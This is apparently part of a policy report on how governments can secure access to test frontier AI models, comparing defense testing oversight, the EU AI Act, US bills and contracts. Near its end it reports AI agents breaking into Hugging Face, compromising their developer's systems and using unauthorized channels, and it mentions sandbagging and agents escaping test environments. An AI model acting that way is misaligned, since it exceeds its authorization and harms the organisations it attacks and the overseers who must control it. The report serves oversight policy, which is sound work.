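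In late 2001 the Pentagon found that SBIRS would cost at least $2 billion more than planned. It restructured the program the next year, took total responsibility away from the contractor and raised the value of the development contract to $4.4 billion. Later tests showed that the first sensor's electromagnetic noise exceeded the limits set for the satellite that would carry it at 148 frequencies. Engineers had to make 39 design changes, which delayed delivery by at least 10 months. The program director blamed earlier managers, who had tried to save money by cutting back on detailed design analysis and component tests (GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2003)).

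By the time GAO published *Space Acquisitions*, the program's estimated total cost had risen from $4.4 billion to $12.2 billion in 2009 dollars, even though the plan now included one fewer satellite. Its first dedicated satellite reached orbit in 2011, about nine years later than originally planned.

### How much of this came from lost expertise?

Reviewers found several causes, and lost expertise contributed to them unequally.

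| Cause | Evidence | Role of lost expertise |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic budget | The contractor's bid was the least realistic of all the cost estimates | Partial: good government estimators might have challenged it |
| Postponed funding | In 1998 the Air Force delayed launches by two years to pay for other priorities | Little or none |
| Changing requirements | 94 changes before the 2002 restructuring | Partial: officials blamed most early changes on management under the policy |
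| Skipped analysis and tests | Noise problems in the first sensor | Probably large |

The third row shows why the causes are hard to separate. SBIRS's top-level requirements had not changed, but the contractor needed to know what they meant in detail. The government had no strong office to settle such questions, so the contractor worked out the answers as it went along. Some of the customer's apparent indecision therefore resulted from the policy.

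No reviewer estimated the cost of the lost expertise. GAO said the exact cost of the earlier management weaknesses was unclear, but it estimated that the first sensor would overrun its contract by $25 million to $54 million and that reworking the second would cost another $20 million to $80 million. Together these come to at most $134 million, which is small compared with the $2 billion increase the Pentagon had already found, though the sensors were only part of the system.

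There are two more reasons not to blame the policy for everything. Most military satellite programs over several decades ran late and over budget, including many that began before the policy. SBIRS costs also kept rising after the Pentagon abandoned the policy. The panel would reply to the second point that mistakes made early in a design are very expensive to fix during final testing. That is plausible, but it makes the claim hard to check.

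The panel's chairman had retired from Lockheed Martin, the SBIRS contractor. Two members were executives of the Aerospace Corporation, which sells engineering help to the Air Force and stood to benefit from the panel's recommendation to make full use of such organizations. The panel's finding about government engineers is still credible because GAO reached much the same conclusion from its own interviews and earlier audits.

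### Deepwater

The Coast Guard made a similar choice in June 2002, when it hired Integrated Coast Guard Systems, a joint venture of Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman, to modernize or replace its ships, aircraft and communications. The program, called Deepwater, was the largest purchase in the service's history, at an estimated $17 billion over 30 years. The joint venture decided what mix of equipment the Coast Guard needed for its missions and then supplied it. The contractors also certified that some of their own equipment met the requirements.

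By 2004 GAO had found that the Coast Guard was doing little to oversee subcontractors' decisions about whether to make something or buy it elsewhere. This was risky because a company that decides where work goes may prefer to keep it in-house even when an outsider would be cheaper.

In the best-known failure, the contractors lengthened eight patrol boats from 110 to 123 feet, at a cost of almost $100 million, and the hulls buckled. The Coast Guard took all eight out of normal service in November 2006. In February of that year, it had suspended design work on a new cutter because of technical risks, after committing about $35 million to the contractors' design. It then planned to buy a design already on the market, according to GAO's *Status of Selected Aspects of the Coast Guard's Deepwater Program*.

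In April 2007 the Coast Guard announced that it would take over as lead integrator. Its inspector general, GAO and the Defense Acquisition University had already criticized the program (Congressional Research Service, 2007).

The contractors' record was mixed. GAO's *Coast Guard* reports that the first ship or aircraft was on or ahead of schedule in seven of Deepwater's ten classes, while problems with designs, technology or funding had delayed the other three. The Coast Guard also had some expertise of its own, but hiring more engineers would not have helped if managers were free to ignore them. The inspector general reported in 2007 that Coast Guard engineers had warned about structural weaknesses in the program's largest cutter before construction, and that managers went ahead anyway.

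The Coast Guard also learned more about the program's costs after taking back control. The $24.2 billion budget set in 2007 was the joint venture's own forecast of its contract costs, rather than a normal government estimate. When the Coast Guard prepared its own estimates, the expected costs and schedules of many items changed. GAO attributed this partly to the Coast Guard's better knowledge of what it was buying. An agency that rebuilds its expertise may therefore appear to perform worse at first, because it finds existing costs that had been missed.

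### The Bradley tests

The Army had its own engineers when it tested the Bradley, an armored vehicle that carries infantry, but it also wanted the program to succeed. In 1985 it fired antitank weapons at Bradleys to learn how well the vehicle protected its crew. James Burton, an Air Force colonel who monitored the tests for the defense secretary's office, objected to how the Army ran them.

GAO's *Bradley Vehicle* (1986) largely supported him. It found that the Army had chosen conditions that made the Bradley look less vulnerable, and that the Army's results did not realistically show likely casualties. The monitoring official reported that the Army had avoided catastrophic losses by aiming away from critical areas, even though the ammunition stored on board would be a major hazard to the crew. He mainly counted casualties per shot, while the Army emphasized damage to the vehicle. A shot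 that killed three soldiers but left the engine running would therefore look much worse on his measure than on the Army's.

A second round of firing began in March 1986, but the Army suspended it because of a disagreement with the Defense Department. That fall Congress required realistic live-fire tests of major armored vehicles and other crewed weapons before full production. Under the law, testers must load a vehicle for combat and fire at it with the weapons an enemy would probably use. The defense secretary can waive a test on the complete vehicle if it would be too expensive and impractical, but has to tell Congress and offer an alternative. The Bradley dispute was one reason for the law, because it gave Congress an example of what the law was meant to prevent.

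The argument about how much testing was enough continued after the law passed. GAO's *Bradley Vehicle Test Plans* (1987) found that the Army planned too few shots with some likely enemy weapons to give statistically significant results. For example, if one hit in ten would set off the ammunition, five shots would probably not show it, and testers would need 29 to have a 95% chance of seeing it happen at least once. The Army planned to supplement its tests with computer models, but GAO's *Live Fire Testing* (1987) found that the Pentagon had made little progress in validating its methods of assessing vulnerability.

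Still, the firing improved the vehicle. Later Bradleys had more armor and a lining to catch fragments.

### What can the Pentagon's chief tester demand?

Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983, after failures such as the M16 rifle's malfunctions in Vietnam. The office oversees tests of whether weapons work in realistic conditions, and it later took over live-fire testing. The armed services still run most of the tests, and DOT&E checks them.

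The director is a civilian, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, who reports directly to the defense secretary and Congress. The law entitles the director to any Defense Department record the director considers necessary. The director can also send observers to tests, and a major program cannot begin operational testing until the director approves the test plan. The contractor's employees may take part in that testing only in the roles they would have when the weapon is in use.

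Before a major weapon goes into full production, the director has to report whether the testing was adequate and whether the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. The Pentagon's leaders can proceed despite a bad report, but they cannot easily claim that nobody told them about the problems.

DOT&E must also send Congress an annual report. If that report is classified or restricted, the director must supply a public version. Neither UK AISI nor CAISI has a comparable legal duty to report its findings.

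### The 2025 staff cuts

On May 27, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to shrink. His memo, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), said an internal review had found redundant and nonessential work that slowed the delivery of weapons. He expected to save $300 million a year.

The order cut the office to 30 civilian posts, but sources differ on how many it had before. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) gives the most often quoted figure, 126 authorized posts, of which 106 were filled. The breakdown by office in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) adds up to 89. Depending on the count, the office lost between two-thirds and three-quarters of its civilian posts.

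It later regained some of them, and by January 2026 the breakdown added up to 45 posts. The cyber team was back up to nine of its former ten. The land warfare team, which covers vehicles like the Bradley, had fallen from 19 to four and recovered only to five.

The office also reduced the number of programs it oversees, from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. The number of programs per civilian post still rose, from about three before the staff cuts to almost six immediately afterward. The dropped programs included the aircraft that the Army wants as a partial replacement for the Black Hawk helicopter, according to the Office of Senator Warren.

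Staff told GAO that they had taken on too many programs, some in fields they did not know, and that weapons with undocumented flaws were now more likely to reach troops. They also worried that the armed services might fast-track more programs to avoid testing requirements. By February 2026, DOT&E was overseeing only 15 of about 110 fast-track programs.

One easily measured loss was ready access to test data. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that supports DOT&E, also manages its test data. Hegseth's memo ended contractor support within seven days, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. For about two months, staff with a legal right to the data had trouble accessing it.

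By the end of July 2026 the Pentagon had also removed DOT&E's annual reports from its website. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross demanded an explanation (Terrill, 2026, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*). In their letter, they argued that Congress always meant the reports to be public (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). The Pentagon called the removal a security measure. In mid-August the files were still on the site but no longer linked, and POGO, a watchdog group, posted copies.

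The removal may not have broken the law, which explicitly requires a report to Congress rather than a web page. The office had issued its latest annual report in March. But a legal duty to produce an unrestricted version made the findings harder to suppress than CAISI's assessments, which the administration could stop publishing.

Nobody has yet traced a defective weapon to the cuts, and one might take years to appear. Much of GAO's evidence comes from employees with heavier workloads, who have reason to dislike the change. GAO also found that the reorganization had streamlined some processes. In Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office* (2025), former officials said the cuts might weaken the office's second opinions without affecting safety. That is possible where the armed services test honestly and well, but an independent office is most useful when their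 testing is poor or dishonest.

### Naval Reactors

Unlike SBIRS, the Navy's nuclear propulsion program kept its own engineers. Naval Reactors, a joint office of the Navy and the Energy Department, is responsible for the reactors in American submarines and aircraft carriers from design to disposal. Contractors build the equipment and run the laboratories, but government engineers set the technical standards, approve designs and keep representatives where the work is done.

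The office also has unusual continuity. Hyman Rickover, the admiral who founded it in the late 1940s, led it until 1982. Each director since has had an eight-year term, whereas the Defense Science Board found that managers of military space programs stayed about two years on average. A director who will still be in office when a reactor goes to sea has more reason to ask hard questions about its design.

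American naval reactors have run for thousands of reactor-years without a known reactor accident. After the space shuttle *Columbia* broke up in 2003, the investigating board recommended Naval Reactors as an example for NASA.

This kind of technical authority is expensive. The Energy Department's share of the program costs about $2 billion a year, more than 100 times CAISI's budget, although that money pays for research and reactor development as well as supervision. Such authority can also make an organization conservative. The Navy tried a sodium-cooled reactor in the submarine *Seawolf* in the 1950s, replaced it after leaks, and has relied on pressurized-water reactors ever since.

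Naval Reactors is only one success, so it supports limited conclusions. It had a single main customer, a fairly stable technology, strong support in Congress and an unusually persistent founder. Any of these might explain its record as much as its in-house engineers do. Technical authority also did not make its leader immune to contractors' influence. In 1985 the Navy secretary censured Rickover for accepting more than $67,000 in gifts from General Dynamics, which built submarines for him.

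### Federally funded research centers

Agencies that cannot hire enough experts can use federally funded research and development centers. Private organizations, usually nonprofits or universities, run these centers under long-term agreements with a government sponsor. The centers can often pay more than the civil service and keep specialists on one subject for decades.

The Aerospace Corporation grew out of a conflict of interest. In the 1950s a private company, Ramo-Wooldridge, supervised the engineering of the Air Force's long-range missiles. Other manufacturers objected that the company saw their secrets while belonging to a group that wanted to compete with them. In 1960 the Air Force helped set up Aerospace as a nonprofit that would give technical advice but not manufacture anything.

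The usual rules for research centers follow from this problem. A center can see government and company data that an ordinary contractor cannot, including trade secrets. In return, it must avoid conflicts of interest, disclose its affairs to its sponsor, and not use its privileged access to compete with private companies. The sponsor must review whether it still needs the center before renewing an agreement, which normally lasts up to five years.

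These rules address conflicts between a center and industry better than pressure from the sponsor. A center that gets most of its income from one department may hesitate to embarrass it. The two months of trouble with DOT&E's test data also show that an agency can depend on its research center much as it might on a contractor. GAO suggested that Congress consider whether the Pentagon needs its own repository.

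### Does the defense experience apply to AI?

SBIRS is weaker evidence about AI evaluators than it first appears, because the Air Force was managing the satellites' development, while UK AISI and CAISI don't manage the development of AI models. The Air Force's lack of engineers led to confused requirements, bad budgets and late deliveries. If UK AISI and CAISI lacked engineers, an AI model would still come out on time, but nobody in government could see the mistakes in its test report. In both cases, evaluators need to notice when evidence is missing, whether it is half of a satellite's drawings or the training record that shows a misplaced penalty.

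DOT&E is a closer match, because it also judges products that others build. But its legal right of access covers the Defense Department's records, and the department has extensive information about weapons it paid to develop. The same right to a government's files on a commercial AI model would give an evaluator very little. The Army also owned the Bradleys, so Burton could argue for aiming at the ammunition, whereas an evaluator needs a company's agreement to test its model without safeguards.

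AI also changes much faster than submarine reactors. A reactor engineer's knowledge stays useful for most of a career, while an AI evaluator's knowledge of training methods may be out of date within a year or two. Government evaluators who leave the companies to gain independence start losing touch with current practice as soon as they leave.

The supply of experts is also different in AI. The Defense Science Board could recommend bringing back retired officials with long experience of space programs, but hardly anyone has retired after a long career in training frontier models. A research center with strict conflict-of-interest rules could keep its staff impartial, but it would have to recruit them from the same few companies as everyone else. In 1946, the Navy sent Rickover and a handful of other officers to learn about reactors at Oak Ridge, a government-owned laboratory. The best places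 to learn how to train a frontier AI model belong to the companies that the evaluators are supposed to check.

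## Would rights written into law or contracts secure access?

No law can give government staff experience of training a frontier model, but a law or contract can oblige a company to open its records and let them test its products. How well this works depends on the terms. The experience of AI evaluators and the Pentagon suggests six tests for an access arrangement:

1. *Is access owed?* Access that depends on goodwill can stop without warning, as it did for UK AISI with Mythos 5.1.
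2. *Did the government fix the terms while it still had leverage?* The Army got full data for the Stryker's new gun from companies competing for the work, but it has never got unlimited rights to the data for the basic vehicle.
3. *Do the terms specify the model version, the information and the time?* The Pentagon can count on receiving only the data items that its contracts list.
4. *Can the evaluator check what arrives and challenge a refusal?* F/A-18 staff rejected 80% of the data deliveries they sampled.
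5. *Does the evaluator have the staff to use the access?* The testers in the sandbagging game had permission to train the models but ran out of time to do it.
6. *Can the evaluator publish or act without the consent of anyone the findings might embarrass?* The Trump administration stopped CAISI from publishing assessments, while a legal duty to report to Congress made the Pentagon's chief tester harder to silence.

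The voluntary agreements with CAISI and UK AISI do poorly on most of these criteria. A company can refuse access without breaking a law, and the public does not know which model versions or how many days of access companies have promised. American officials have also interrupted both testing and publication. The scheme under Executive Order 14409 sets a maximum of 30 days and no minimum. Voluntary testing has still produced results, such as finding vulnerabilities that OpenAI fixed before releasing GPT-5. A legal right to access matters most when a company or its government does not want a model tested.

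### What can the EU demand?

The EU AI Act makes access a legal duty. It covers developers that put general-purpose models on the European market, wherever the developers are based. It places extra duties on those whose models pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The AI Office can investigate such a model in stages:

1. The office can begin with a "structured dialogue", an informal exchange with the developer.
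2. Under Article 91, the Commission can demand the technical documents that the Act requires developers to keep, plus any other information it needs to judge compliance. The request must state its purpose, a deadline and the possible fines.
3. Under Article 92, the office can evaluate the model itself if the documents do not settle the matter, or if it is investigating a systemic risk. It has to consult a board of national representatives first.
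4. For that evaluation, the Commission can demand access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. It can appoint independent experts to do the work.
5. Under Article 93, if the evaluation raises serious concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce it. It can also restrict the model's sale or have it withdrawn.

Article 91 of the AI Act covers the kind of process data that the Pentagon's maintenance exception leaves out. The Act requires developers to document how they trained a model and where the data came from. For models with systemic risk, they must also describe their own tests and the results. An official could use Article 91 to ask whether the reward system could see a model's written reasoning, which an evaluator of Google's experimental model would have needed to know.

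Article 92 is vaguer and does not mention activations, versions without safeguards or permission to train the model further. "Other technical means" could include all of them, but a developer could argue that they are unnecessary, and the Act sets no timetable for settling the argument. The Act leaves the detailed arrangements for evaluations, including how the Commission selects outside experts, to separate implementing rules. These details matter because if a right to access takes six months to enforce, the company may already have replaced the model.

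A developer that refuses access, or intentionally or negligently supplies misleading information, can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. A developer can challenge a fine before the EU's Court of Justice.

The Act is weakest when a developer keeps a model off the European market. If no European customer could use Mythos 5.1, for example, the AI Office probably had no basis for demanding access to it. The Act also mostly excludes models that a company uses only internally, so Europe could not rely on it to learn of the powerful unreleased models that employees of Anthropic and OpenAI have described.

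### Did the 2026 amendments delay these powers?

The EU amended the Act shortly before the AI Office was due to begin enforcing the rules for general-purpose models. The amending law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect on July 27, 2026, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the amendment postponed the obligations from August 2026 to December 2027 for many "high-risk" systems, a category that includes software for screening job applicants.

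The Digital AI Omnibus kept the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models on schedule for August 2, 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Developers' duties took effect a year earlier, though they have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

The Omnibus also gave the AI Office sole responsibility for overseeing AI systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company makes both. This gives the office a clearer reason to examine a chatbot's filters, tools and instructions as well as the model.

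It is uncertain how forcefully the office will use its powers. They had been in effect for only four months by early December 2026, and the Commission can send an Article 91 request without announcing it, so outsiders may not know about the first requests. The EU's cybersecurity agency cannot use Article 92 itself and had to negotiate for access to Mythos 5.

The AI Office also depends on hired expertise. In 2025 it invited bids for about €9 million of technical help evaluating models for risks such as weapons development, hacking and loss of control. Hiring contractors is reasonable for a new office, but its staff still have to judge whether the contractors' tests work.

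Political pressure is another limit. The office is part of the Commission, which also negotiates trade with the United States, and President Trump has threatened tariffs against countries whose digital rules he considers unfair to American companies. The Act does not require the office to publish its evaluations, so the Commission could legally leave an awkward finding unpublished.

### What does "appropriate" access mean?

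The Code of Practice gives developers a way to show that they meet the Act's requirements. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta refused. A company that does not sign must still comply with the Act and can try to show compliance in another way.

The outside evaluators covered by the Code are independent testers whom the developer appoints, normally before release, not the AI Office. The developer can do without them if the model is similarly safe to one already assessed, or if the developer searched early for qualified evaluators and found none. Under the Code, signatories should also give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access after release to the most capable version on the market, the version with the fewest safeguards, and any written reasoning. These access terms are more specific than anything known about the American agreements.

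The word "appropriate" still leaves room for disagreement about the rest. Charnock and colleagues note a similar problem in AEF-1, another standard for outside evaluations. The standard calls for "sufficient technical access" to assess the characteristics being evaluated, but does not explain when each kind of access is necessary.

In experiments, Goyal and colleagues found that the most useful kind of access varied with the task, which suggests that access should depend on the question being investigated. A rule could require the evaluator to state the question and how confident the answer must be, and require the company to provide whatever is needed to reach that confidence. For example, a limit of 500 queries would be too low to rule out a failure that occurs once in 1,000 conversations.

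### Two bills in Congress

The most detailed testing proposal in the U.S. Congress is the *FRONTIER Act*, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. It would require "very large" developers to hire private verifiers licensed by a new Commerce Department official, the Under Secretary for AI Security. A developer would be "very large" if, over three years, it took in more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development.

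The main rival proposal is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), which Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced in September 2025. The bill would require developers to take part in a testing program at the Energy Department. The policy database AGORA reproduces its text.

| | FRONTIER Act | Hawley–Blumenthal bill |
|---|---|---|
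| Who gets access | Licensed private verifiers | The Energy Department |
| What they can demand | Unredacted materials, records, staff, systems and other information reasonably necessary for the assessment | Code, training data, weights and details of training and design, if necessary for the program |
| Timing | Continuing access, with a report at least every six months | The developer must comply before it deploys the model; no limit on how long testing can take |
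| Penalty for refusal | Up to $1 million per violation per day, and possibly a court order | At least $1 million a day and a ban on deployment |
| Who sees the findings | The government and the developer at the same time; the public sees a redacted version | The developer gets a report; Congress gets recommendations that draw on the results |
| Power over a dangerous model | The Commerce Secretary can suspend or restrict it | None once the developer has complied |

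The FRONTIER Act would require developers to give access to private companies acting as verifiers, so CAISI could not use the Act to run its own tests. The government could get a verifier's unredacted reports and supporting materials on request, and could order an extra assessment at any time. Officials would therefore depend on the verifiers' skill as well as the developers' candor.

The bill is fairly strong on access. A developer could impose security rules, but only ones "narrowly tailored" to protect trade secrets and confidential business information, and the verifier would have to describe any material limit on its access in its report. The developer could not soften the report before officials saw it, because both would receive it at the same time. It could redact the public version, but officials who thought it had removed too much could ask for a review, which the Under Secretary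 would have to finish within 30 days.

The bill would also require large developers to send the government summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. The verifiers' assessments would cover those models too. This is much better than the AI Act's treatment of models that never reach a customer.

The bill is less specific about what a verifier can do with a model. A right to "systems" might include access to a version without safeguards, or permission to train the model, but the bill mentions neither. It also does not require an assessment before each release. A company could launch a model after one report and replace it before the next, although a verifier would have to send a supplementary report within seven days of deciding that an earlier finding was no longer valid.

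A fine of $1 million a day would burden some companies much more than others. A developer that barely qualified as very large would have average revenue of about $4.6 million a day, so the fine for one continuing violation would take more than a fifth of it. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, or about $55 million a day, the fine would take less than 2%. Such a company could refuse access for a month before a release and pay about $30 million in fines. The possibility of a court order therefore probably matters more than the fine.

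The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would give the government a stronger right. A developer disputing a request could not lawfully release the model in the meantime, so delay would hurt the company more than the evaluator. But officials could hold up a release by asking for more documents, and the bill sets no deadline for them to finish. An administration feuding with a developer could use that power to punish it.

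The bill would also let a company deploy a model that tests badly, because it bans deployment only by companies that do not take part. If testers found that a model could help design a biological weapon, the company could still release it as long as it had supplied everything they asked for. To stop the release, Congress would have to pass another law, or officials would have to find other powers, such as export controls.

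Neither bill settles who would pay for enough government staff. The draft Great American AI Act, which preceded the FRONTIER Act, would have given CAISI $100 million a year, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. The FRONTIER Act includes no such funding in the nine sections outlined in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The Hawley–Blumenthal bill authorizes no money for the Energy Department's testing. The department does have national laboratories with large computers and weapons specialists, but they would have to drop other work to do the testing.

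### A mandatory test with a deadline

OpenAI proposed a different arrangement in June 2026, in which CAISI would have to evaluate models before release but could not block them. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the requirement would therefore bind only to the extent that CAISI had the staff and tools to finish evaluations on time.

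Suppose CAISI had two teams, each able to test one model in 20 business days. They could test about 25 models a year if the models arrived evenly. But on September 22, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI launched three models between them. One would have had to wait about four weeks for a team, and under a 20-day deadline, the company could have released it untested. A government could also create this loophole by underfunding CAISI, without repealing anything.

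A deadline is still reasonable, because without one a slow agency could block a release indefinitely. Congress could allow the agency one extension when developers submit several models at once, or require it to publish a notice whenever a model is released untested, so that customers would know.

Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, has suggested dividing the work of testing AI models. According to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026), she wants NIST to set standards and both government and private testers to check models continuously. A committee aide said that the government might test whether models help with nuclear or biological weapons, while private groups might test whether agents deceive their operators or escape from test environments. The government would then run the tests that most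 need its secret knowledge. But Cantwell released principles rather than a bill, and the penalties are still to be negotiated.

These proposals were unlikely to pass in the fall of 2026. Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" and pressed for a vote, according to Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson had signaled that the House would not act on AI before the election, and Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors but shows no action after the bill went to committee on July 23. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that Congress does not pass before its term ends in early January 2027.

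### Disclosure in California and New York

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments and say how much outsiders took part. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days and send it regular summaries of the risks from internal use. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, but they must report incidents within 72 hours.

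These laws give the public a company's account of its own work, but they do not let government evaluators query the model. If a company published a score of 12% on a virology test, an outsider could check whether the score was consistent with the company's framework, but could not repeat the test, try better prompts or see whether the company had run it ten times. Disclosure is still useful because it gives evaluators specific claims to test and makes false statements riskier for the company.

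The legal definition of an incident also limits what developers must disclose. Goyal and colleagues note that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face breach, because the law's definition focuses on death, bodily injury and catastrophic risk. The only outside investigation of the breach was limited to seven questions agreed in advance, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information. The FRONTIER Act would probably have covered the breach, because it counts any "loss of control" of a frontier model as a critical safety incident, even if no one is hurt.

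Legislators have found it easier to require disclosure than access. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state bills through June 2026, concludes that the most demanding bills failed, while more modest ones that matched what companies already did became law. The FRONTIER Act, if passed, would bar states from setting their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risks. California and New York would then have to rely on whatever the federal office required and enforced.

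### What can a government ask for as a customer?

A government can require access in a purchase contract without waiting for a new law. In an April 2025 memo on buying AI, the White House budget office told agencies to write contracts that let them monitor an AI product's performance and risks, and to guard against vendor lock-in.

The December memo concerns the political neutrality of language models. It requires agencies to obtain basic documents, such as the supplier's acceptable-use policy and a summary of the model's design and limits. They can ask for more about training and evaluations when the use calls for it, but the memo discourages them from demanding sensitive technical data such as model weights. An agency following this guidance could learn a fair amount about a product and still be unable to investigate it in depth.

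The General Services Administration proposed a standard AI clause for its commercial contracts in March 2026, days after the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. The draft focused on the government's concerns as a customer. It would require suppliers to keep government data out of training, report security incidents quickly and let agencies use their AI for any lawful purpose. It would also let the government run benchmark tests. These would help an agency check the product it was buying, but would not give it training records, internal test results or a version without safeguards.

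A clause written for evaluators would need more specific promises:

1. Before the award, and before each major update, the developer gives a named government evaluator the version it intends to supply and one without safeguards, for at least 20 business days.
2. It labels every version and reports changes to the weights, filters, tools or settings.
3. It answers a fixed list of questions in writing. The list includes whether the reward system could see the model's reasoning, how often the company ran each internal safety test, and whether it trained on similar questions. The evaluator can inspect the records behind the answers.
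4. The evaluator chooses the tests, and the company may not keep or train on the questions.
5. If the company delivers late or refuses, the agency withholds part of the payment, and a technical expert whom both sides accepted in advance settles the dispute within a week.
6. The evaluator can share its findings with other government testers and publish them. The company can ask it to remove dangerous details or trade secrets but cannot veto the report.

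The clause would also have to cover the public model. Agencies often buy special versions, such as Claude Gov, whose safeguards differ from the public version's. An evaluator with rights only to the government's version might learn that it refuses too many military requests, but not whether the public version helps terrorists.

Officials would have to insist on these terms before choosing a supplier. Commercial suppliers do not customarily provide training records, so the White House would probably need to make the clause standard, or Congress would need to authorize it.

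A contract can secure access only from companies that want the contract. Anthropic gave up Pentagon business worth up to $200 million, at most 1% of its $20 billion annual revenue, rather than accept terms it disliked. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic offered federal agencies their chatbots for $1 for the first year, and under a contract like that an agency has almost no payment to withhold. The companies may also value government customers for prestige or influence, but that gives the government no leverage over a developer that never bids. A purchasing clause would give no access to models from Moonshot or Z.ai, or to an American model that its developer chose not to sell to the government.

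### Developers' objections

The industry's most serious objection is the risk of theft. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would let the Energy Department demand weights and training data but sets no security standard for storing them. Keeping several companies' copies in one place would create a very attractive target for spies. The department's work protecting nuclear secrets offers some reassurance, but evaluators rarely need to take the weights away. Charnock and colleagues describe interfaces that let evaluators use some grey-box and white-box methods without direct access to the parameters, along with logs of every file they open. A law could require companies to provide deep access on their own premises and to hand over physical copies only in exceptional cases.

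Trade secrets also raise a constitutional question in the United States, because the government may not take private property without compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that this protection can cover secret data that a pesticide company gave regulators under a legal promise of confidentiality. But the company had no such claim over data it submitted after the law was changed to specify how officials could use that data. A testing law would therefore be safer from such claims if it stated in advance who could see a developer's records and how they could use them.

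Companies also object to the burden. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports industry complaints about an "aggressive auditing regime" and data-sharing requirements in the draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act. Twenty business days is a long wait when a rival may release a better model next week, and answering evaluators' questions takes engineers away from development. Evaluators could do most of their testing on a nearly finished version, so that only a shorter check of the final one would delay the release. Standard terms would also save companies from negotiating each evaluation from scratch.

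Another objection is that a law listing the required kinds of access would become outdated as evaluation methods change. The FRONTIER Act avoids this by requiring whatever is "reasonably necessary", but a company's lawyers can argue about that phrase for weeks. A general right in the law would work better if combined with a short list of minimum access that officials update every year. Developers could plan to provide the access on the list, and evaluators could ask for more when a strange result required it.

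Developers also have good reason to fear political misuse, given how the US government treated Anthropic in 2026. A right of access gives more power to officials who may be in a dispute with a company. The FRONTIER Act includes some protection against this. To suspend a model in an emergency, the Commerce Secretary would have to identify an imminent catastrophic risk and describe the conditions for lifting the order. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90 unless the secretary made a new finding. The developer could also demand a quick hearing and go to court. The June export controls on Anthropic's models had none of these limits.

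## Would outside auditors or evaluators inside the companies do better?

Private evaluators sometimes get access to a model while a government evaluator has to wait. On September 22, 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, published a summary of its pre-release evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5. The White House had asked Anthropic to withhold that model, among others, from UK AISI until American officials had reviewed it. A government short of staff and access could leave the testing to such groups and act on their reports, but it would then depend on the evaluators, who may themselves depend on the developer.

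### Six days at OpenAI

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI let two METR employees and one from Redwood Research investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) confirms the limits that Goyal and colleagues listed, such as the six days on site and OpenAI's right to redact anything nonpublic. Its fuller account makes some of them look more reasonable and reveals others.

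METR and OpenAI first planned a two-day visit. METR's investigators had about 285 transcripts of the agents' work, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. When METR pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited the team back twice in August, and on the last visit it supplied 1,196 transcripts from a broader search. Under a fixed two-day contract, METR would have had to draw its conclusions from the first set.

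METR had proposed close equivalents of six of the seven agreed questions in an earlier post. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the hacking benchmark the agents were attempting had contributed to their behavior. The agreement left out how the behavior arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned remedies were adequate. OpenAI also set the dates. The scope excluded the agents' use of unauthorized message boards in training since May and their continued compromise of OpenAI's own systems after the July 13 cutoff. A government deciding whether to trust a company with its next model would probably care most about the questions left out.

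OpenAI said it withheld the main model because it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted it from research access", even for its own researchers. That was a sensible precaution with a model that had just attacked another company, but it meant the investigators could not test whether the model would have done something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the model as an internal prototype that the company did not intend to release, so an evaluator who tested only products would not have come across it.

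OpenAI says the outside assessment informed its own analysis. But METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check the claims in it, so its involvement is not an endorsement of OpenAI's account.

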